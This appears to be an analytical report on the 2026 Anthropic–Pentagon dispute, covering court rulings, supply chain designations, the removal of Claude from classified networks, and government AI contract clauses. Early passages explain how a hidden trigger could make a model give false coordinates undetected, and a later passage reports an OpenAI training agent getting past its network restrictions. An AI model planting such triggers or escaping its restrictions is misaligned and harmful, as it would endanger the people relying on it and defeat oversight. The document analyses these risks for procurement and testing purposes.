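The government's lawyers then turned to models Anthropic had not yet delivered, arguing that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model and would need a new one within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

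Trained refusals are the easiest of these changes to find. In his September opinion, Katsas wrote that Anthropic's willingness to enforce its contract through training gave the Pentagon reasonable grounds to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Testers can look for such refusals by giving the model simulated attacks. If it refuses one request in 1,000, a test with 10,000 realistic requests will almost certainly reveal this.

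Such a test can miss rarer failures. If testers see no failures in 10,000 requests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. A network that handles a million requests a day could still have up to about 300 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble users' requests, which is hardest to ensure for a future war.

A hidden trigger would be even harder to find. Someone could train a model to give false coordinates whenever a prompt contains a particular code word. Testers who never use that word could run ten million prompts without detecting the trigger, and no established method can rule one out by examining the weights.

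Anthropic would have trouble using such a trigger, though. It cannot send the code word into the enclave, so it would have to pick something that users will type anyway, like the name of a country. The more common the word, the more likely testers are to use it too. The company also could not choose when the model failed. An enemy who could get the model to read documents would have a better chance, because they could put the code word in the documents.

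None of this is unique to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the district court noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The two courts disagreed about how much weight the Pentagon could give this concern, but the precautions are the same for every supplier. An agency can give a new model to one small unit first, or run it alongside the old one for a month and compare their answers. For important questions, it can also consult a second company's model.

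The Pentagon did not dispute that it controls when a new Anthropic model goes into use, so it could also decline a new version, though it would then be left with an ageing model.

### How old the model is on its first day

According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the leader in AI changes every month, "maybe every week". Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that from February 2024 to June 2026 the median time before a new model took the lead was longer, at about seven weeks.

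Suppose an agency submits the leading model for testing and approval takes 12 weeks. At an average of one change every seven weeks, the lead will change about 1.7 times in that period. If the changes came exactly seven weeks apart, the lead would have changed once by the model's first day of use if the agency had submitted it within two weeks of its taking the lead, and twice if the agency had waited longer.

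The gap then grows until the agency installs a replacement. If the agency starts testing the next model only when it has approved the last one, each model will be three or four leading models behind by the time it is replaced. If the agency starts testing every new leading model as soon as it appears, it will never be more than two behind, but it will often have to test two models at once. Cutting approval to six weeks would leave the model at most one behind on its first day, but would also halve the time testers have to find rare failures.

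Using an older model may not matter much for summarising reports, which it can do well. The newest leading model may also come from a company with which the agency has no contract. The lag is more serious if the newer version fixes a weakness that attackers already know about, because the enclave's model will keep that weakness for at least another 12 weeks unless the agency can block it another way.

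### Ways to end a deployment

Agencies that use a model as a hosted service can drop it quickly. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That day, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for trying out models, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff only in December, told them it would disable the service and preserve their user history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Trump gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology.

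| Way to end it | Who acts | What happens to the model | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a hosted service | Developer, host or agency | Users lose access, but the host may still have a copy | Hours or days |
| Licence expiry | Nobody has to | The copy keeps working, though using it breaks the licence | A date set in advance |
| Contract termination | Either party, if the contract allows it | The copy keeps working, but new versions and support stop | The notice period |
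| Removal by the customer | Agency and host | The copy is gone, if staff find all the backups | Often months |

When a licence expires or is terminated, an agency with a segregated deployment loses the right to use the model but can still run it. A developer that suspects an agency of doing so would have trouble proving it. The developer could encrypt the weights with a key that stops working on a set date, but an agency is unlikely to accept a timed kill switch in a system that troops depend on.

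A customer may also need help from the supplier it is leaving. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move from Claude to another supplier if it wanted one. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. When Trump ended the relationship, he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth announced that the company would keep providing services for up to six months. Both sides would be better off agreeing in the original contract how long a transition lasts and whether the developer must repair serious faults during it.

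A developer may want to suspend a model without ending the contract. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. No known public source establishes whether the pause reached government deployments.

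The pause might not have applied to government networks at all, because they often run older models. If it did, OpenAI could have enforced it only where it controlled the service or the host cooperated. A developer in Anthropic's position could only advise the agency to disconnect the model's tools. A contract could require the developer to tell the agency about any such pause and the reason for it, so the agency can decide whether to keep its own agents running.

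### The 180-day removal order

The Pentagon's order to remove Claude is the main public example of a customer withdrawing a commercial model from classified systems. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave the armed forces 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The deadline was 1 or 2 September, because the district court dates her memorandum to 5 March and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March.

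The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no workable alternative. A unit requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, just after the deadline, about a tenth of classified work had not moved, by Michael's count. The Pentagon therefore seems to have missed the deadline for that work, unless Davies had granted exemptions.

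After the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). No official account goes further, and no outside body is known to have checked the claim. It fits poorly with Michael's narrower answer in November, when he reportedly ruled out only "war activities" and supply chain work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

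Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results. The Pentagon could test the replacements with the prompts it used to approve Claude. The results would be better evidence than users' impressions, especially for tasks where a fast answer can be wrong.

It is also easier to stop using a model than to remove it, because staff have to find the copies on operational servers, test machines and backups. They can search for files that match the checksum of the delivered weights, but the search will miss a copy that someone has compressed or fine-tuned.

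The agency should then preserve the logs for inspectors. An investigator might also need the weights, to run the model again and understand why Claude flagged a particular building. The agency could give one encrypted copy of the weights to its inspector general and delete the rest, but Davies's order seems to forbid this without an exemption, and a thief could steal the stored copy.

Work the model has already done is harder to withdraw than the model itself. Trade associations for government contractors told the district court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contain work done with Claude. A contractor can quickly delete Claude and still have thousands of lines of code that Claude wrote inside a logistics system. If the Pentagon really suspected hidden flaws in Claude's output, it would have to review that code as well as remove the model.

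## When the developer and the government disagree

The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal after negotiating with Anthropic for about six months over how the department could use the model. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The most detailed public account of the negotiation comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which drew on the parties' emails and statements the government did not dispute.

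### From the demand to the deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had worked under both prohibitions since it first used Claude.

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin found their correspondence consistently respectful, but the two sides were sharper in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and news reports quoted Pete Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

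Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not claim that its models were unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

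Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, and it is unclear whether the law would let the government rewrite a supplier's terms or make the supplier retrain a model.

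He hardly needed the law for the copies he already had, because Anthropic could not stop anyone from using them. The law would have mattered more for the next model, especially if the Pentagon wanted one that refused fewer requests. An order to train such a model would be harder to enforce than an order for more ammunition. The government would have to rely on unwilling engineers to do the work well, and it would have good reason to distrust the result.

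Lin took the threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The government could answer that a military can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, and that dependence is most worrying in that case. But an official who expected a company to sabotage its software would be unlikely to force it to deliver more.

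### The president's order and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have required a company that sold boots to the army to cancel its Claude subscription, even if only its marketing staff used it.

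The supporting documents came after the announcement. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations under two different statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received letters about them the next day. Anthropic (2026) stated in its D.C. Circuit filing that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

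Negotiations continued in the meantime. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It filed two rather than one because the two statutes send challenges to different courts, as Lawfare explained.

### An "approval role" and a questioned operation

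In his memorandum, Michael explained why he now regarded a difficult negotiation as a security threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had been hostile in the press. He also made two accusations about military operations, both of which are contested.

He wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain", without saying when or how. Three weeks later he told the court that he had meant the meeting of 4 December and the real-time calls for exceptions. The district court found no sign of a wider demand. An exception would have relaxed the rule, but a company executive would have decided when to grant it. The two sides could therefore have seen the same offer differently, as either flexibility or control.

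The other accusation, that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, is based on one executive's comment to a software vendor. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to this use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit majority later cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and the doubt this created about whether the model would perform as expected. If this was the same incident, Michael did not share the doubt the majority relied on, because his memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted" by the contract.

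### Government interest in Mythos

The government was seeking Anthropic's help while government lawyers were calling the company a security risk. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. The district court cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

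Lin had temporarily blocked the president's order on 26 March, which explains NASA's interest. But the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, where the other designation still applied. Its staff could argue that Mythos is a safer purchase than Claude, because an engineer can confirm a software flaw before acting on it, while a missile defence crew may not have time to check an answer. However, the removal order covered all Anthropic products, and it is unclear whether the agency had an exemption.

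### The two statutes

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, called it "rarely used".

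| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus a "significant" supply chain risk |
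| Other steps | Consult procurement officials, obtain a risk assessment and explain the decision to Congress | Notify the supplier and let it respond; Hegseth acted immediately, citing an urgent national security interest |
| Reach in this case | Pentagon purchases for national security systems, including through subcontractors | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |

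The account of Section 4713 comes largely from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The description of the notice requirement comes from a report on Anthropic's later petition.

Section 3252 does not allow the defense secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' purchases or from business unrelated to national security systems. The Pentagon's regulations also exempt equipment a contractor buys incidentally. For example, a firm building a command system could not put Claude in the system, but its personnel department could still use Claude to write job advertisements.

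### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Lin decided for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her ruling covered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252.

She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Lin ruled that it had not, for several reasons:

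- Michael's memorandum complained that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had recorded no security concern about them.
- Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. On that view, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

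At a hearing, Lin asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The government generally has to warn an American company and hear its response before labelling it a security risk and shutting it out, unless the matter is urgent. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He was mistaken, and a warning could have changed the outcome by giving the company a chance to correct him. Lin saw no urgency about future models because the Pentagon decides when to install them.

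The judge held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed which ones he had considered, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees.

The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. This is one of the more serious defects, because an official who is losing patience with a supplier is badly placed to judge whether that supplier has become dangerous.

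The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, set out the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agreed that courts should review national security decisions and that companies may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep Claude out of a weapon system, as Lin's ruling permits, but it does not explain why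 the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under Section 4713. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Lin had concentrated on what the company could do after delivery.

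On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the statute, as described by the National Law Review and in Anthropic's later petition, was roughly as follows:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of a product.
2. To manipulate something can simply mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it, without any bad intent.
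3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and so controls how the model operates.
4. Restrictions built into the model can therefore be a supply chain risk, even if Anthropic is open about them and means well.

The majority wrote that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This makes sense from a commander's point of view, because if a defence system fails to stop a missile, the damage is the same whether a saboteur or a cautious engineer caused the failure.

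But almost any design decision "arranges" how a product works. On this reading, a manufacturer that limits the top speed of its trucks is manipulating the trucks. The definition excludes very little, so suppliers have to rely on the other requirements, such as the finding that no less intrusive measure is available. The majority gave them little help there, because it treated balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's job.

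The majority's reasoning is especially awkward for an isolated deployment, because training is the main technical influence that a developer in Anthropic's position keeps after it hands over a model. Lin was reassured that Anthropic had no access to the running copy, but the majority found a risk in what the company had done before delivery. A developer can't remove that risk by giving up its remaining connections to the enclave.

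The majority also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, according to MeriTalk. The only such episode in Lin's ruling occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. If the majority meant that episode, the episode is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a defence system.

On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice, reasons for the decision and a chance to contest it. The majority found no retaliation because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

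Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk, but this appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts what she wrote.

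Henderson's account of what Congress wanted is persuasive, though the statute's text supports her less clearly. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a wider law. However, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and the last item in such a list usually resembles the others, which favors her reading. Her reading would still let the Pentagon reject Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, so the department would lose less than suppliers lose under the majority's reading.

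### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be right, because a company can be a "person" that might "manipulate" a system without being an "adversary" that might "subvert" one. But the rulings conflict on three other matters.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
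| Did Anthropic need a hearing beforehand? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No; prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Did the skipped steps matter? | Yes; a proper process might have changed Hegseth's mind | No; it would not have affected his decision |

The courts may have disagreed about motive partly because they reviewed different actions. When Hegseth first threatened the designation, he made it conditional on Anthropic refusing the contract term. Trump also complained that the company was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service". Both facts support the D.C. Circuit majority's view that the contract was the cause. But a contract dispute with the Pentagon does not explain an order to every federal agency or a ban on private business with Anthropic. Punishment explains those two actions better, and Lin reviewed them while the D.C. Circuit did not.

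Lin has the better argument on the hearing. Michael was still trading contract drafts with Anthropic on 4 March, and the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. It could probably have waited a week or two to hear the company's response.

Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If that court agreed with her and the D.C. Circuit ruling stood, only the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict.

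### What binds Anthropic and its customers now

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under Section 4713 | In force | The Pentagon excludes Claude, and contractors may not use it in Pentagon work |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Struck down | None |
| President's order to all agencies | Agencies may not carry it out | Civilian agencies can buy Claude if they want to |
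| Ban on all business with Anthropic | Struck down | Military contractors may use Claude in their other work |

An agency can still decide for its own reasons not to buy Claude. The General Services Administration's October agreement with Anthropic suggests that much of the civilian government is open to Claude again.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's procedures, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The government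 opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek reported, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That argument is hard to accept, because the court had published an opinion on a rarely used statute and had said in April that the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court will probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and they leave out the many rehearing requests the court denied. Even if the court grants this request, the designation will probably remain in force until the court rules, unless it also grants the suspension it refused in April.

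In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the final ruling in August. If it has, and it wins, the president's order to all agencies could take effect again.

### Responses short of designation

Both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Several were available to the Pentagon, and others to Anthropic.

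| Response | Who can choose it | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the sale | Either side | Each keeps its principles, and nobody has to prove bad faith | Of little use once the model is part of working systems |
| Narrow the task | Both, by agreement | The agency keeps the model for work that nobody disputes | Staff may drift into forbidden uses |
| Use a second supplier | Agency | The agency can do the disputed work without changing the first contract | It has to test and maintain two models |
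| Agree an exception procedure | Both, by agreement | Officials know in advance who can lift a restriction and how quickly | The developer has to trust the agency's use of it |
| Terminate the contract | Either side, if its terms allow | It ends the relationship without calling the supplier a threat | Copies already delivered keep working until staff remove them |

Declining a sale is least disruptive if the developer does it before an agency has integrated the model. For GenAI.mil, where this dispute began, the Pentagon could have left Claude out and offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the models the portal ended up with. Leaving Claude off the portal would not have settled the terms for classified networks, where it was the only commercial model and the Pentagon could not replace it quickly.

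Limiting what Claude was used for suited those networks better. The department could have kept Claude for undisputed work and connected a different model to any autonomous weapon. An agency can partly enforce this division in its own software by not connecting Claude to weapon controls. Surveillance is harder to separate because permitted and forbidden work can involve the same data.

Hegseth wanted "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, so he would probably have rejected this on principle. In practice, tracking each supplier's limits seems manageable with two suppliers and two prohibitions.

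An exception procedure agreed in advance, such as a 48-hour emergency suspension, would have addressed Michael's complaint about calling Anthropic during an operation. It would work better for weapons than for surveillance, because surveillance is rarely too urgent to allow an hour for consulting a lawyer.

Termination was the obvious last step, especially as Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but it is unclear whether the department took it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the California court that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

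The Pentagon's best argument against these milder responses was that it often received Claude through other companies' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model from them. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has barred. This is only a partial answer, because the restriction exempts off-the-shelf products and applies only after the government has barred or suspended a supplier, or proposed to, through a process with its own safeguards.

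The Pentagon could instead have specified in each contract which models the contractor may use. Changing so many contracts would have taken time, but the designation did not avoid that work, since Kirsten Davies's removal order required officials to add the ban on Anthropic's products to "all current and future contracts".

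## What precedent these arrangements set

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon will matter to other suppliers if later judges, buyers or companies follow its outcome. People sometimes call a single contract a precedent even though nobody has copied it. One case can influence later ones in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of precedent | Test | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
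| Court ruling | Does another judge have to follow it? | A trial judge's decision in someone else's case |
| Contract template | Do later contracts with other parties contain the same terms, or does a rule require them? | Two contracts that share a phrase but limit use differently |
| Market expectation | Do companies or buyers outside the deal adopt its terms when no rule makes them? | One supplier's announcement |
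| Company commitment | Has the company kept it when breaking it would have paid? | A promise that no customer has challenged |

Contract wording can spread from one agency to another without the terms that determine what users can do. For example, two agencies could both sign contracts for "all lawful purposes", but one contract could let the developer block requests while the other requires it to switch off its filters.

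### The ruling that binds other suppliers

Judge Rita Lin's ruling in California settles what the government may do to Anthropic under the measures she reviewed. Another supplier in a similar dispute could cite her reasoning, and other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

The D.C. Circuit's September opinion binds that court's later panels. Congress assigned challenges to Section 4713 exclusions to that court, so the opinion applies to suppliers nationwide. As four trade associations explained in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), any federal agency, not only the Pentagon, can exclude a supplier under this section. A civilian agency that disliked a model's built-in refusals could therefore cite the opinion too, but it would have to find a significant risk and conclude that national security required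 the exclusion.

The opinion allows agencies to exclude a supplier over its restrictions but does not require them to, so an agency that accepts a developer's prohibitions can still sign a contract that includes them. The opinion could also lose its force if the full court rehears the case.

### Did the all-lawful-uses wording spread?

The "lawful use" standard spread within the Pentagon. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February, and Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April. Vincent reported that in May eight companies, including those two, agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

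The Pentagon had made the demand in negotiations with Anthropic in autumn 2025, before Hegseth turned it into a department rule with his memorandum. It is unclear whether officials had changed every existing contract by his July deadline.

Accepting the clause was also a bigger concession for OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models proprietary, than for Reflection, which makes open models. A company that publishes its weights has already given up most of its control over how people use them.

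The limits attached to the phrase vary much more than the phrase itself. OpenAI kept control of its safety stack and obtained a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. Google reportedly agreed to help modify its filters on request and accepted wording that its models "should not" be used for surveillance and weapons. OpenAI may have obtained more because it was negotiating while the Pentagon was losing the only commercial model on its classified networks.

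The all-lawful-uses clause is therefore a Pentagon template, but neither company's limits are. A developer that opens talks with the department in 2027 should expect the clause in the first draft but can still negotiate the terms that follow it.

### OpenAI's request for equal terms

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms as OpenAI, and specifically to try to resolve the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI described this request on 28 February but did not report an answer. When it added the surveillance wording two days later, it hoped the changes would "help create a pathway for other labs". The Pentagon also planned a working group where AI developers and cloud companies could discuss terms, though taking part would not entitle them to equal terms.

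Google's contract is the best evidence that the request failed. If the reports are accurate, either the Pentagon did not offer Google the terms that OpenAI had, or Google accepted weaker ones. The first seems more likely, because a developer has little reason to prefer a contract that requires it to change its filters. It is unclear whether the Pentagon offered OpenAI's text to Anthropic before their talks ended in early March.

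OpenAI's decision to publish extracts may have helped other developers more than the request did, because a company negotiating with the Pentagon can now quote the ban on using purchased data to track Americans and ask for the same wording.

### The GSA clause for civilian agencies

GSA came close to adopting the Pentagon's terms for the agencies that buy through it. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft clause GSA released on 6 March, contained both the licence for any lawful government purpose and the ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies.

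Lawyers quickly connected the ban on refusals to Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described it as "clearly written in response to" the Pentagon dispute. The timing roughly fits, since the clause is dated February 2026, after the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses, but GSA may have written it before Hegseth designated Anthropic.

Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) argued that the draft extended the Pentagon's demand to every AI vendor and left suppliers no room to negotiate. Companies on GSA's main purchasing schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose access. The draft did allow some negotiation, because a supplier could revise the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order if the agency consented.

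Contractors objected strongly. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. GSA then removed both provisions from its June draft, and the trade association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency may use the system for | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
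| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Supplier terms that conflict with the clause | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Agency's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data go directly into or come out of the model. The clause covers new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

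The clause is not yet a formal rule, despite Mondaq's title. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that officials can use immediately. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. During that process, the agency could bring back the March terms and suppliers could object again.

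The clause still overrides conflicting supplier terms, which may include a developer's named prohibitions. A ban on mass surveillance plainly conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose, but it could probably stand under a licence limited to the contracted work, such as summarising benefit applications. The clause could still override the ban if an agency wrote surveillance into the description of the work, so a developer should read that description as carefully as the clause.

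Some of GSA's terms protect safeguards. A contractor must tell the agency within seven days if a change materially weakens the model's guardrails. The system must also give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The March draft imposed similar duties, which were in tension with its ban on refusals.

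Officials can still pressure suppliers. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told FedScoop that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the milder duty to prioritise accuracy left officials some room to coerce suppliers, but he considered the final version of the clause much less open to political misuse, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

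The Pentagon's demand appeared in a draft for civilian agencies but was removed within about three months. Civilian agencies now have a template for protecting their data, but GSA has not made "all lawful uses" their standard. The Pentagon's contracts still follow Hegseth's rule.

### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

People often compare Anthropic's dispute with two earlier ones over government work. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use image recognition to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

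Google stuck to its decision to leave Maven and lost some business as a result, but its wider commitment did not last. It removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and the following year it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Its published principles were useful evidence of its intentions in 2018 but did little to predict what it would sell in 2026.

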